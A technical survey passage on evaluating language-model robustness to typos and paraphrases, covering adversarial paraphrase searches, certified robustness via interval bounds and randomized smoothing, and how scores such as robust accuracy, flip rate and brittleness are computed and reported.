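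A tester who can see the probabilities of the answer letters can steer the search more precisely. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, picked the likeliest wrong option for each multiple-choice question, $y^*$, and looked for the rewording that made the model most likely to choose it:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \log P(y^*\mid x').$$

In each round, GPT-4.1-nano proposes rewordings of the best candidates so far. The program keeps those that raise the probability of the wrong option, and GPT-4.1-mini checks these against the original question. Checking only these candidates saves money because GPT-4.1-mini is the more expensive model. For most of the models tested, the probability of the wrong option stopped rising within about 30 rounds.

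The test used 347 MMLU questions on which all the tested models had favoured the correct option. A question counted as a failure if at least one of 30 trials produced a wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation. The failure rate rose from 10% with the original wording to 37% with the wording the search found for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 64% to 81% for Llama-3-8B. Some of the added failures probably came from invalid variants, because two human judges agreed with only 77% and 68% of the checker's approvals.

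This search targets one wrong option, so it may miss a rewording that leads the model to a different wrong option. It also relies on the model naming an option before explaining its choice, and Liang and colleagues leave models that reason before answering to future work.

They found that the successful rewordings were usually longer than the originals and had a more varied vocabulary, and suggested that this may obscure the point of the question. But they compared the successful rewordings with the originals, not with harmless rewordings, so the extra length may be the proposer's style. *Hallucination-R1* reports this comparison for another paraphraser and finds that harmful and harmless paraphrases were of similar length.

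#### Training a paraphraser to cause errors

*Hallucination-R1* trains a paraphraser by trial and error, rewarding paraphrases that keep the meaning, differ from one another and make a small model answer wrongly. After training, the paraphraser can write variants for any model without seeing that model's answers.

Training a model to write the paraphrases may not be necessary. The trained model, which has three billion parameters, wrote five paraphrases of each TruthfulQA question that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. For 86% of these questions, at least one paraphrase caused an error. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without this training, reached 85% when given the same instructions. Those instructions suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few users would write, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often ordinary rewordings cause errors.

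#### What the result covers

A tester who uses word swaps can list the permitted variants before the search begins. If a language model rewrites the input instead, the variants are those it writes and the checker accepts, so the result depends on both the rewriter and the checker. When Hou and colleagues replaced their rewriter, Qwen2.5-32B, with GPT-4o, the share of solved problems on which Gemma 3 27B failed rose from 25% to 35%.

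A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same rewriter, checker and search budget for each. It also needs a new search for each model, since a wording that causes an error in one model often doesn't cause one in another.

### Reporting the search budget

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many variants of each item were tried. *Hallucination-R1* tests GPT-5, since succeeded by stronger models, on paraphrases of SimpleQuestions items that it had answered correctly. With one paraphrase per item, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of the items. With five, it failed on at least one paraphrase for 26.0% of them. If every paraphrase had independently had the same 9.9% chance of causing a failure, the second figure would have been about 41%, so the failures were concentrated on certain questions.

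In Hou and colleagues' experiments, raising the limit from 15 rewrites to 50 increased Llama-3-8B's failure rate from 64% to 88%. A tester can report the failure rate at several limits, just as they can report it for several sizes of permitted change. If the rate is still rising at the largest limit, a longer search would probably find many more failures. If it has levelled off, continuing the same search would find few more, but a different search or a stronger rewriter may.

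## Proving that no variant in the set fails

However long a search runs without finding a failure, the next variant might still be one. A certificate removes this doubt for a question, because it proves that the model is correct on every variant in the set. The share of questions with a certificate, known as certified accuracy, is a lower limit on robust accuracy, just as accuracy under search is an upper limit:

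$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{robust accuracy}\le\text{accuracy under search}.$$

Suppose a tester has certificates for 60 of 100 questions, and a search finds failures on 25 of the others. The remaining 15 are undecided, because a model can be robust on a question even when the tester can't prove it. Robust accuracy is therefore between 60% and 75%.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network's computation with a range that must contain it, whichever variant the network receives. Researchers first used it on images, and Jia and colleagues adapted it to swapped words. It has four steps:

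1. For each position $i$ in the text, list the permitted words $S_i$, including the original word.
2. Look up the vector $\phi(w)$ of every word on the list and draw the smallest box that contains them all. In coordinate $j$ the box runs from $\min_{w\in S_i}\phi(w)_j$ to $\max_{w\in S_i}\phi(w)_j$.
3. Carry the ranges through the network, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, take the bottom of each range that has a positive weight and the top of each range that has a negative one. The highest value is the reverse. If a function never falls as its input rises, apply it to both ends of the range.
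4. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no variant can change the answer.

Suppose a one-word review, "good", may become "great" or "decent". The vectors are (3, 1) for "good", (4, 1) for "great" and (2, 2) for "decent", and the model classifies the review as positive if $2x-y$ is above 0. In the box that contains these vectors, $x$ runs from 2 to 4 and $y$ from 1 to 2. The lowest possible score in the box is $2\times2-2=2$, so the model must classify all three versions as positive.

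Computing a certificate can be much faster than searching because the work hardly depends on the number of variants. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while a genetic search on the same reviews took over three hours.

### Why a robust model may not get a certificate

The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose a word has two permitted forms, with the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the score is $x+y-0.5$. Both forms score 0.5, so the model is robust. But the smallest box around them includes the point (0, 0), where the score is −0.5. The lower bound is negative, so the method can't certify the model, even though neither form has that vector.

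Changing the coordinates to $x+y$ and $x-y$ solves the problem in this example. The forms become (1, −1) and (1, 1). The first coordinate is now always 1, so the score is exactly 0.5 everywhere in the box and the model can be certified. Jia and colleagues used the same idea by letting the network learn a transformation of the word vectors before they drew the boxes. This raised the share of film reviews they could certify in a development set from at most 52.2% to 72.5%.

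The ranges lose more precision in later layers because they don't record how numbers depend on one another. If one layer copies a number between 0 and 1 into two places and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. In a deep network, these errors can build up until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything.

### Training a network that can be certified

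Interval bounds prove almost nothing about an ordinary network, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to have tight bounds by minimising a weighted sum of the usual error and the upper bound on the error for the worst variant. They began with small boxes and gradually enlarged them to full size.

They used the lists of permitted words described in the section on distances, which depend only on the original review. They trained the network against all the neighbours and applied the language model's filter for improbable words only in testing, so the network could not specialise in the neighbours that passed the filter.

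The table shows the results for a small convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With four random variants of each review added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 75.0% |

With certified training, the true robust accuracy on these reviews is known to within a percentage point. For the network trained on random variants, it could be from 0.3% to 35.2%. A stronger search might find more failures, or the interval bounds may be too loose for a network that wasn't trained to keep them tight. But certified training lowered accuracy on the original reviews to 81%, compared with 89% for ordinary training.

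In parallel work, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certified networks against a few typos or synonyms instead of a change to every word. A box around every position would be too pessimistic here, because it allows all the characters to change at once. For a budget of three changes, they took every variant with one change and moved it three times as far from the original. The region spanned by these points contains every variant with up to three changes, because adding three displacements $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ to the original $x$ gives the average of three such points:

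$$x+d_1+d_2+d_3=\tfrac13\big[(x+3d_1)+(x+3d_2)+(x+3d_3)\big].$$

The small budget also let Huang and colleagues check their results by trying every variant, up to 1.4 million for one sentence. They compared certified training with adversarial training, which adds the failures found by an attack to the training data. On film-review sentences with up to three typos, the adversarially trained network was right on 74.9% under the attack but on only 25.8% when they tried every variant, so the attack had missed failures on about half of the sentences. One missed failure came from changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times". The network with certified training scored 73.1% on both tests. With synonyms, which gave at most about 5,000 variants per sentence, the attack missed far fewer failures, and the adversarially trained network fell only from 76.8% to 74.6%.

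### Bounds on the robustness radius

Trying every variant can prove that none fails, and it is practical when the budget is small enough. Yang and colleagues found their lower bounds on the robustness radius this way, and they used attacks to find the upper bounds.

An attack that changes fewer words gives a tighter upper bound, so Yang and colleagues designed one for this purpose. After each step, it keeps the most promising texts and looks ahead to find where the next change would do the most damage. Against BERT on full film reviews, its successful attacks changed an average of 2.9% of the words, compared with 8.5% for TextFooler, the greedy attack described earlier.

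The table shows the share of texts on which trying every variant proved BERT robust. Each word had at most five substitutes.

| Task | 1 word changed | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Full film reviews | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not tested |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

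These figures are exact, because every text either passed on all its variants or had a known failure. But the method gets much slower as more words change. Certifying a full review took on average 3 seconds for one changed word, 4 minutes for two and 1.8 hours for three. The method needs only the model's answers, so a tester could use it on a current language model if few words change and the model's answers don't vary between runs.

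### Randomized smoothing

For larger sets, a tester can get a guarantee from the model's answers alone by changing the system under test. Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input then only slightly changes the share of copies that get each answer.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, gave each word a list of up to 100 similar words and made each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from its list. A word and its synonym have lists that largely overlap, so most copies of a reworded text could equally have come from the original. Let $g(x,c)$ be the probability that the classifier puts a random copy of $x$ in class $c$. Let $o_i$ be the smallest share of word $i$'s list that also appears on the list of one of its synonyms. If an attacker may change every word, then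 for every permitted variant $x'$

$$|g(x',c)-g(x,c)|\le q,\qquad q=1-\prod_i o_i.$$

In the worst case, the correct class $y$ loses $q$ and a rival gains $q$. The vote therefore can't change if

$$g(x,y)-g(x,c)>2q\quad\text{for every other class }c.$$

Suppose the copies split 70% to 30% in favour of the correct class, a margin of 0.4, and each changeable word's list overlaps by at least 99% with those of its synonyms. With 22 changeable words, $2q=2(1-0.99^{22})\approx0.397$, which is below the margin, so the correct class is guaranteed to win the vote. With 23, $2q$ is about 0.413 and the guarantee no longer holds.

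TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues trained BERT on randomly altered reviews and added the vote, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, where they used a convolutional network, smoothing gave a certified accuracy of only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds.

Choosing random replacements from longer lists makes the vote more stable, but the copies become less faithful to the original. With a convolutional network on film reviews, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on the originals and 65.6% certified accuracy, while lists of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%. With lists of 1,000, both figures fell to between 65% and 68%.

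The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because the tester estimates the vote from a sample. It also covers only the vote, not the classifier inside it. A service that runs BERT once on each user's text therefore isn't covered. To be covered, it would have to use the vote, which takes many runs per text.

### What stands in the way for large generative models

Interval bounds become looser with depth, as Huang and colleagues warned after testing networks of only a few layers. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, still used two-layer classifiers of film reviews. Under synonym swaps like those of Jia and colleagues, the certified accuracy of ordinarily trained networks was 0%. Attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50%, so their true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

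With certified training, one recurrent network, which read a text one token at a time, classified 83.7% of reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, its answer was proven to stay correct with any number of copies of an irrelevant passage added, even if synonyms were swapped in both the passage and the review. The guarantee is impressive because it covers inputs of unlimited length. But the network is tiny, and getting similar bounds for a large language model would probably require training it for that purpose. A tester would also need access to the model's weights, which developers of closed models don't provide.

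Free-form answers are harder to certify than labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a paper on tampering with training data, points out that changing one output token affects the probabilities of all later tokens, and that different outputs can overlap in meaning. Both problems also arise when the input changes. For the notebook problem, a proof that the reply stays identical would be needlessly strict, because "8 euros" and "She gets €8 back" are both correct. A proof that the reply stays correct would have to cover the grader as well as the model. A final number or the letter of an option is easier to certify, because a program can extract it and count it in a vote.

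Paraphrases are also hard to certify because nobody can list them all. Interval bounds require a list of permitted words to build each box, and smoothing requires a measure of how much the random copies of two texts overlap. A tester could have a model write 50 paraphrases and certify the model under test on those, but running it on all 50 would give the same result without a certificate.

### What recent certificates for language models cover

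Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report certificates for language models, but these often prove less than the word "certificate" suggests. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. Their program first cuts the input down to its most important words. It then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, keeps the largest group of copies with similar meanings and takes a vote. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

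These radii are better treated as estimates than as proofs. They apply to the shortened text, and a change to the full question could alter which words the program keeps. Wang and colleagues replace a worst-case factor in the formula with the share of the vote, which is justified only if two events are roughly independent. The proof also assumes that masking a changed word makes the copies of the two texts identical. That would be true if the program filled the gap using only the surrounding words, but it uses a synonym of the word it removed.

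The mathematics result gives another reason for doubt. The definition of the radius allows any word to replace any other, so a certified model would have to keep its answer even if a number in the problem changed. The old answer could then be wrong, as in the earlier example of a new notebook price.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether small shifts in the vectors of all the input tokens could change the most likely next token in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. They reported that no allowed shift could change it for 45 of 50 texts when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they considered the whole vocabulary. These results fall short of a strict proof because part of the calculation uses a sampled estimate, doubled for safety, instead of a guaranteed bound.

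The larger limitation is that the shifts were small, at most about 7% of the shift needed to reach the nearest other token, so the original is the only real text in the set. The result may help researchers understand the network, but it doesn't cover any typos or synonyms. Zhang and colleagues also built a set from five paraphrases of a sentence for BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, but they used it to study which words the model attends to, not whether its answers stay correct.

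*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes a third approach. It offers guarantees for random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning, rather than for the worst case. Like the probabilistic robustness defined earlier, such a guarantee allows some variants to fail. The paper leaves long answers to future work.

### The set as written

Even a correct proof covers only the perturbation set the tester wrote down, including any invalid variants in it. The lists that Jia and colleagues used allow "worst" to become "toughest", "badly written" to become "desperately written" and "incredible" to become "unthinkable". If a review calls something "the worst film of the year", a certificate requires the model to give the same negative verdict on "the toughest film of the year", which could be praise for a war film. The model can therefore be certified on that review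 only if its verdict doesn't reflect this difference in meaning. The same problem appeared in the earlier result on handwritten digits, where a model with a valid proof kept its old answer after the digit had changed.

The proof also doesn't cover wordings outside the set, such as the many paraphrases that word swaps can't produce. A model certified on all $10^{31}$ variants of a typical film review can therefore still fail on a person's paraphrase of it.

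## Turning results into a robustness score

After grading the answers and removing invalid variants, the tester has a table of results with a row for each item and a column for each wording. The tester can calculate several scores from this table, and they can differ widely. The examples below use four questions, each asked in its original wording, with typos, and as a paraphrase. A 1 means the model answered correctly.

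| Question | Original | Typos | Paraphrase | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 67% |

The model gave 8 correct answers out of 12, so its average accuracy is 67%. Its worst-variant accuracy, the lowest accuracy under any single transformation, is 50%. Its robust accuracy is 25%, because it answered only question A correctly in all three wordings.

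### How the scores are related

Robust accuracy can never exceed worst-variant accuracy. Let $c_{it}$ be 1 if the model is right on item $i$ under transformation $t$ and 0 if it is wrong, counting the unchanged original as one of the transformations. The lowest value in a row can't exceed any other value in that row, so for every $t$

$$\min_{t'} c_{it'}\le c_{it}.$$

Averaging over the items gives robust accuracy on the left and accuracy under $t$ on the right. This holds for every transformation, including the one with the lowest accuracy, so

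$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\text{worst-variant accuracy}\le\text{average accuracy}.$$

Robust and worst-variant accuracy are equal only if every item that fails in some wording also fails under the worst transformation. In the table, typos cause errors on B and D, but the paraphrase causes another on C.

The accuracy under each transformation does not determine robust accuracy. Three transformations with accuracies of 75%, 50% and 75% could give a robust accuracy of 50% if the failures overlap as much as possible, or 0% if no item fails more than once.

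Adding variants can never raise robust accuracy, but it can raise average accuracy. Suppose the tester adds a fourth wording, all in capitals, and on it the model gets A wrong and the other three right. Average accuracy rises to 69% and worst-variant accuracy stays at 50%, but robust accuracy falls to 0%.

Cao and colleagues measured this effect on RobustAlpacaEval, their benchmark with eleven wordings of each request. They scored Llama-2-70B-chat on its worst wording of each request and varied the number of wordings included. The score was 29.2 with one wording, 21.0 with two, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with all eleven. The model and the requests stayed the same, so a model that scores 14.0 on one test is not necessarily more robust than a model that scores 9.4 on another. Two such scores are comparable only if they cover the same set of wordings.

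Average accuracy depends on the mix of wordings. If the tester added two more paraphrases with the same results as the first, average accuracy would rise from 67% to 70%, while robust accuracy would not change.

Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording, which is 100% in the table. They treat this share as an estimate of what the model knows but doesn't reliably retrieve, and in some cases it was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wordings. The estimate can be too high because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently for each wording, would get at least one of ten wordings right 94% of the time. Guessing matters less in their study because it used free-form answers.

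### Counting flips

The original and the paraphrase both have an accuracy of 75%, but the model's results differ on two of the four questions. C went from right to wrong and D from wrong to right, so the changes cancel out. To count both, a tester can use the flip rate, the share of items on which the model's correctness changes, as the *FLUKE* score did. If $l$ is the share of items that go from right to wrong and $g$ is the share that go from wrong to right, then

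$$\text{change in accuracy}=g-l,\qquad \text{flip rate}=g+l.$$

For typos, $l$ is 25% and $g$ is 0, so accuracy falls by 25 points and the flip rate is 25%. For the paraphrase, both are 25%, so accuracy doesn't change and the flip rate is 50%.

Studies don't all count flips this way. *Fragile Reasoning*, described earlier, counted only changes from right to wrong and divided by all pairs, which would give 25% for the paraphrase. A tester could also divide by the three questions the model originally got right, which would give 33%. The same column can therefore have a "flip rate" of 25%, 33% or 50%.

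Faghih and colleagues compared the grader's verdict on the original question with the most common verdict across all its wordings. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy by both methods, 16.9%, yet the two verdicts differed on 23.1% of the questions. Not all of these differences were changes in correctness, because the grader could mark a question as not attempted. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, Qwen3-0.6B had 0.0% accuracy by both methods, yet the verdicts differed on 9.1% of the questions, so nearly all of those differences must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

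### Measuring relative loss

Some studies divide the drop in score by the original score, which can be misleading for individual items. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a loss of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%. If the original score is 0 and the variants score higher, the ratio is undefined.

In the table, the average over the two variants is 1 for A and 0.5 for each of the others. The relative loss is therefore 0% for A, 50% for B and C, and undefined for D. Without D, the average loss is 33%. But overall accuracy fell only from 75% on the originals to 62.5% on the variants, a relative loss of 17%.

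Ackerman and colleagues use Cohen's $h$ instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. Scaled to run from −1 to 1, it is

$$\tilde h=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p'}-\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right),$$

where $p$ is the score on the original and $p'$ is the average score on the variants. It is defined for every pair of scores, and reversing a change only reverses its sign. For the four questions it is 0, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The average is −0.125, but the average without the signs is 0.375, so the small net decline hides larger changes in both directions. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, showed the same pattern on PopQA, with −0.04 and 0.16.

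### Measuring agreement between answers

Correctness can stay the same while the answer changes. If a model answers 12 to one wording of the notebook problem and 17 to another, it is wrong both times, but it is hardly consistent. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define paraphrase consistency as the share of $k$ paraphrases that receive the most common answer:

$$PC@k(x)=\frac{\max_a |\{i:a_i=a\}|}{k},$$

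where $a_i$ is the answer to paraphrase $i$. The score for a whole test is the average over its items. Answers of 8, 8, 8 and 12 have a consistency of 75%. If all the answers differ, the score is $1/k$ rather than 0.

A tester who has recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong can't calculate this measure. In the table, D has two wrong answers. The average consistency over the four questions and all three wordings is 75% if those two answers are the same and 67% if they differ.

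A consistent model can still be wrong, like the one that always answered 12. Flouro and Chadwick asked a small model for the largest planet in ten ways, and its most common answer appeared only twice. After they compressed the model with a method their company developed, its most common answer appeared six times, but it was "the largest planet is the sun". They advise reporting consistency only alongside accuracy.

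Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose a measure that also registers changes in the model's confidence. Take $N$ wordings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a request, and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$ and $L_j$ the number of tokens in it. The measure is the average change in log-probability per token when another wording replaces the one that produced the response:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}.$$

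Suppose a model gives the same two-token answer to two wordings, assigning it a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. Then $\psi=\tfrac12\ln 4\approx0.69$, although a user would see no difference. The measure can detect sensitivity even when the answer stays the same, but it requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, changes to the prompt's template affected every model more than paraphrases or spelling errors did. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect on six of the eight.

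### Splitting the variance

A model's results vary partly because some items are harder than others and partly because wording matters. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model gets item $i$ right, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares over the $N$ items. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total variance}}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording variance}}.$$

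This is because the item variance is the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, and the wording variance is $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$. When we add them, the averages of $p_i^2$ cancel and leave $\bar p-\bar p^2$.

In the table, the shares are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and their average is 2/3.

- The total variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222.
- The item variance is (1/9 + 0 + 0 + 1/9)/4 = 0.056.
- The wording variance is (0 + 2/9 + 2/9 + 2/9)/4 = 0.167.

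Brittleness is the wording variance divided by the total variance, here 0.167/0.222, or 75%. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up each variance across the benchmarks before dividing.

Because brittleness is a ratio, a very accurate model can have high brittleness. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in three wordings each and makes one mistake in the 300 answers. Its brittleness is 67%, because wording accounts for most of the small variance in its results. A model that gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording has a brittleness of 0%. Guessing also raises brittleness, because a guesser's results vary randomly between wordings. Brittleness therefore needs to be reported with accuracy, and preferably with the wording variance too.

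Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so their wording variance also includes any run-to-run randomness. They add that harsher changes would automatically raise this variance, so brittleness scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set of changes.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates three random sources of variance: the items, the prompt variants and repeated runs. Their effect on an average shrinks as the tester adds items, variants or runs. Adding more doesn't reduce the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes with that choice.

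### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, is among the broadest tests of this kind. The figures here come from the October 2026 version and differ from those in earlier versions, such as the loss of up to 12% that Tran cites.

The main test covers six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. It uses 15 transformations in four groups:

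- Word-level changes are typos, missing small words, merged words, split words and two kinds of extra spacing.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases change the words, the grammar or both.

A variant counts as equivalent if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. GPT-5 judged 2,400 variants and found that 99.8% kept the crucial information. Three experts also checked a smaller sample and agreed with one another on 89% of it. But the 2,400 variants cover only typos, missing small words, merged words and split words, so they don't include the transformation that hurt Claude Opus 4.5's performance most, which inserts one to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters.

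The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging transformation in each group. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which Romanou and colleagues obtained by resampling the six benchmarks. The last row is the average loss over all 15 transformations, calculated from their published results.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals | 78.6% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
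| Word-level changes | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) | 9.4 (5.0 to 17.2) |
| Padding | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) | 21.6 (15.1 to 28.5) |
| Added context | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) | 14.8 (9.1 to 20.3) |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) | 0.0 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Average over all 15 changes | 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The paper's headline loss of about 21% is from padding with quotation marks, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points to 21.9%, a loss of half its correct answers. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the loss may come from replies in which the grader found no answer. Across all 15 changes, the same model lost an average of only 4.7 points, close to GPT-5's 4.1. These figures are for prompts without worked examples. When prompts included worked examples, padding with quotation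 marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27.3 points.

The settings for word-level changes are severe. Each word has a 50% chance of a typo, a much higher rate than most people's, so the losses in that row probably overstate what ordinary users would experience. The figures don't include robust accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's worst-variant accuracy was 72.2%, so its robust accuracy over the 15 changes and the original can't be higher than 72.2%.

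Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It also accounted for over half on MMLU and on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have become similarly competent on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in robustness. Another possible explanation for GPQA is that models guess on hard questions.

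A single transformation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and it counts any change, even two neighbours swapping places. The average rank correlation with the original order ranged from 0.63 for line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, where 1 means an identical order. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94 and two separate swaps give 0.89, so many of the changes were probably small.

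The losses of up to 45% from pairs of changes, described earlier, are much larger than the differences of about 2 to 10 points between the models' original scores.

Two other benchmarks required free-form answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the errors into its code, for example writing "numbe r" as a variable name, so the code would not run. It is doubtful whether these variants preserve the task, since a programmer might also copy a name as given. On GSM8K, added context raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 53.8% to 65.6%.

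Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made only a small difference to its robustness. Romanou and colleagues tested this with typos, missing small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without step-by-step reasoning (2.8 points) and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it (2.4 points). In both cases, the number of errors rose by about a third, so the smaller loss mostly reflects the lower starting error rate.

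### RobustAlpacaEval

RobustAlpacaEval dates from 2024 and the models it tested are now outdated, but it shows how much the choice of score can matter. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, then checked and revised them by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's response with its own and estimated the probability that the model's response was better. A score of 50 therefore means that GPT-4 Turbo judged the model to be as good as itself.

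| Llama-2-70B-chat | Score |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 32.2 |
| Average over all eleven wordings | 29.2 |
| Worst wording of each request | 9.4 |
| Best wording of each request | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues chose the worst and best wordings separately for each request, so no single way of writing would produce either score across the whole test. The model looks better than GPT-4 Turbo if only the best score is reported, and very weak if only the worst is. They consider eleven wordings enough because the scores were levelling off, although the eleventh still lowered the worst score by about half a point.

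The seven models rarely shared a worst wording, as noted earlier, and their full rankings of the eleven wordings agreed little too. Cao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the models rank the wordings in the same order. It was 0.24 for all seven models, 0.44 for the three Llama models and 0.55 for the two Gemma models. They conclude that models from one family agree more, but $W$ tends to be higher when there are fewer models. With $m$ models that rank the wordings at random, its expected value is $1/m$, which is 0.14 for seven models, 0.33 for three and 0.50 for two. Converting $W$ to the average correlation between pairs of models,

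$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

gives 0.11 for all seven models, 0.16 for the Llama models and 0.10 for the Gemma models. By this measure, agreement was weak everywhere, and there is little sign that family made much difference.

### Choosing a score

Average accuracy suits a test about ordinary users. Robust accuracy is the better choice when the test is about an attacker or when a single wrong answer would do serious harm.

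Worst-variant accuracy is useful when the same change affects every input. For example, if a developer's software put five quotation marks around every message, Llama-3.1-8B would lose 21.6 points on tasks like those in the benchmark, and the average loss of 4.7 points would be a poor estimate. Few people type questions that way, so the 21.6-point loss is not a good measure of what ordinary users would experience.

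A developer who can choose the instruction may care most about a model's score with the best wording. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the maximum score across wordings for this purpose, and suggests checking the chosen instruction on new items because it may have done well by luck. For developers of general models, it recommends the average. The choice between maximum and average can greatly change how good a model looks. In a test of finding rhymes, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum accuracy, 74%, but their averages were 17% and 15%.

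*State of What Art?* also found that removing incorrect paraphrases hardly changed the rankings by maximum or average. This finding doesn't apply to robust accuracy, because one invalid variant is enough to fail an item.

A percentile is a compromise between the average and the worst case. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces a method for estimating how accuracy is distributed over 100 or more instructions without running every combination of instruction and item. A tester could then report, for example, the accuracy a model reaches with 95% of the instructions. Unlike the minimum, this figure doesn't keep falling as the tester adds more instructions of the same kind.

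The spread between the best and worst results shows whether wording matters, but minimising it can make a model worse. Cao and colleagues combined a model's predictions over all eleven wordings, which removed the spread completely because every wording then led to the same response. Llama-2-13B-chat's worst score rose from 4.8 to 17.3, but its average fell from 24.0 to 17.3, so someone using an average wording would get worse results than before.

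In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for keeping such measures separate from accuracy. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks for AI agents, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which would be hard to see from accuracy alone.

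### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a robustness score only if the report gives the following:

- Every transformation, with its settings and the number of variants per item. "Typos" could mean one per question or one in every second word.
- The criterion of sameness, who or what checked it, which transformations the check covered and how many variants failed.
- Which part of the prompt changed, and whether the tester took the minimum for each item or for the whole test.
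- Whether the tester fixed the variants in advance or searched for failures, and the search budget.
- Accuracy on the original inputs, and whether losses are in percentage points or relative to that accuracy.
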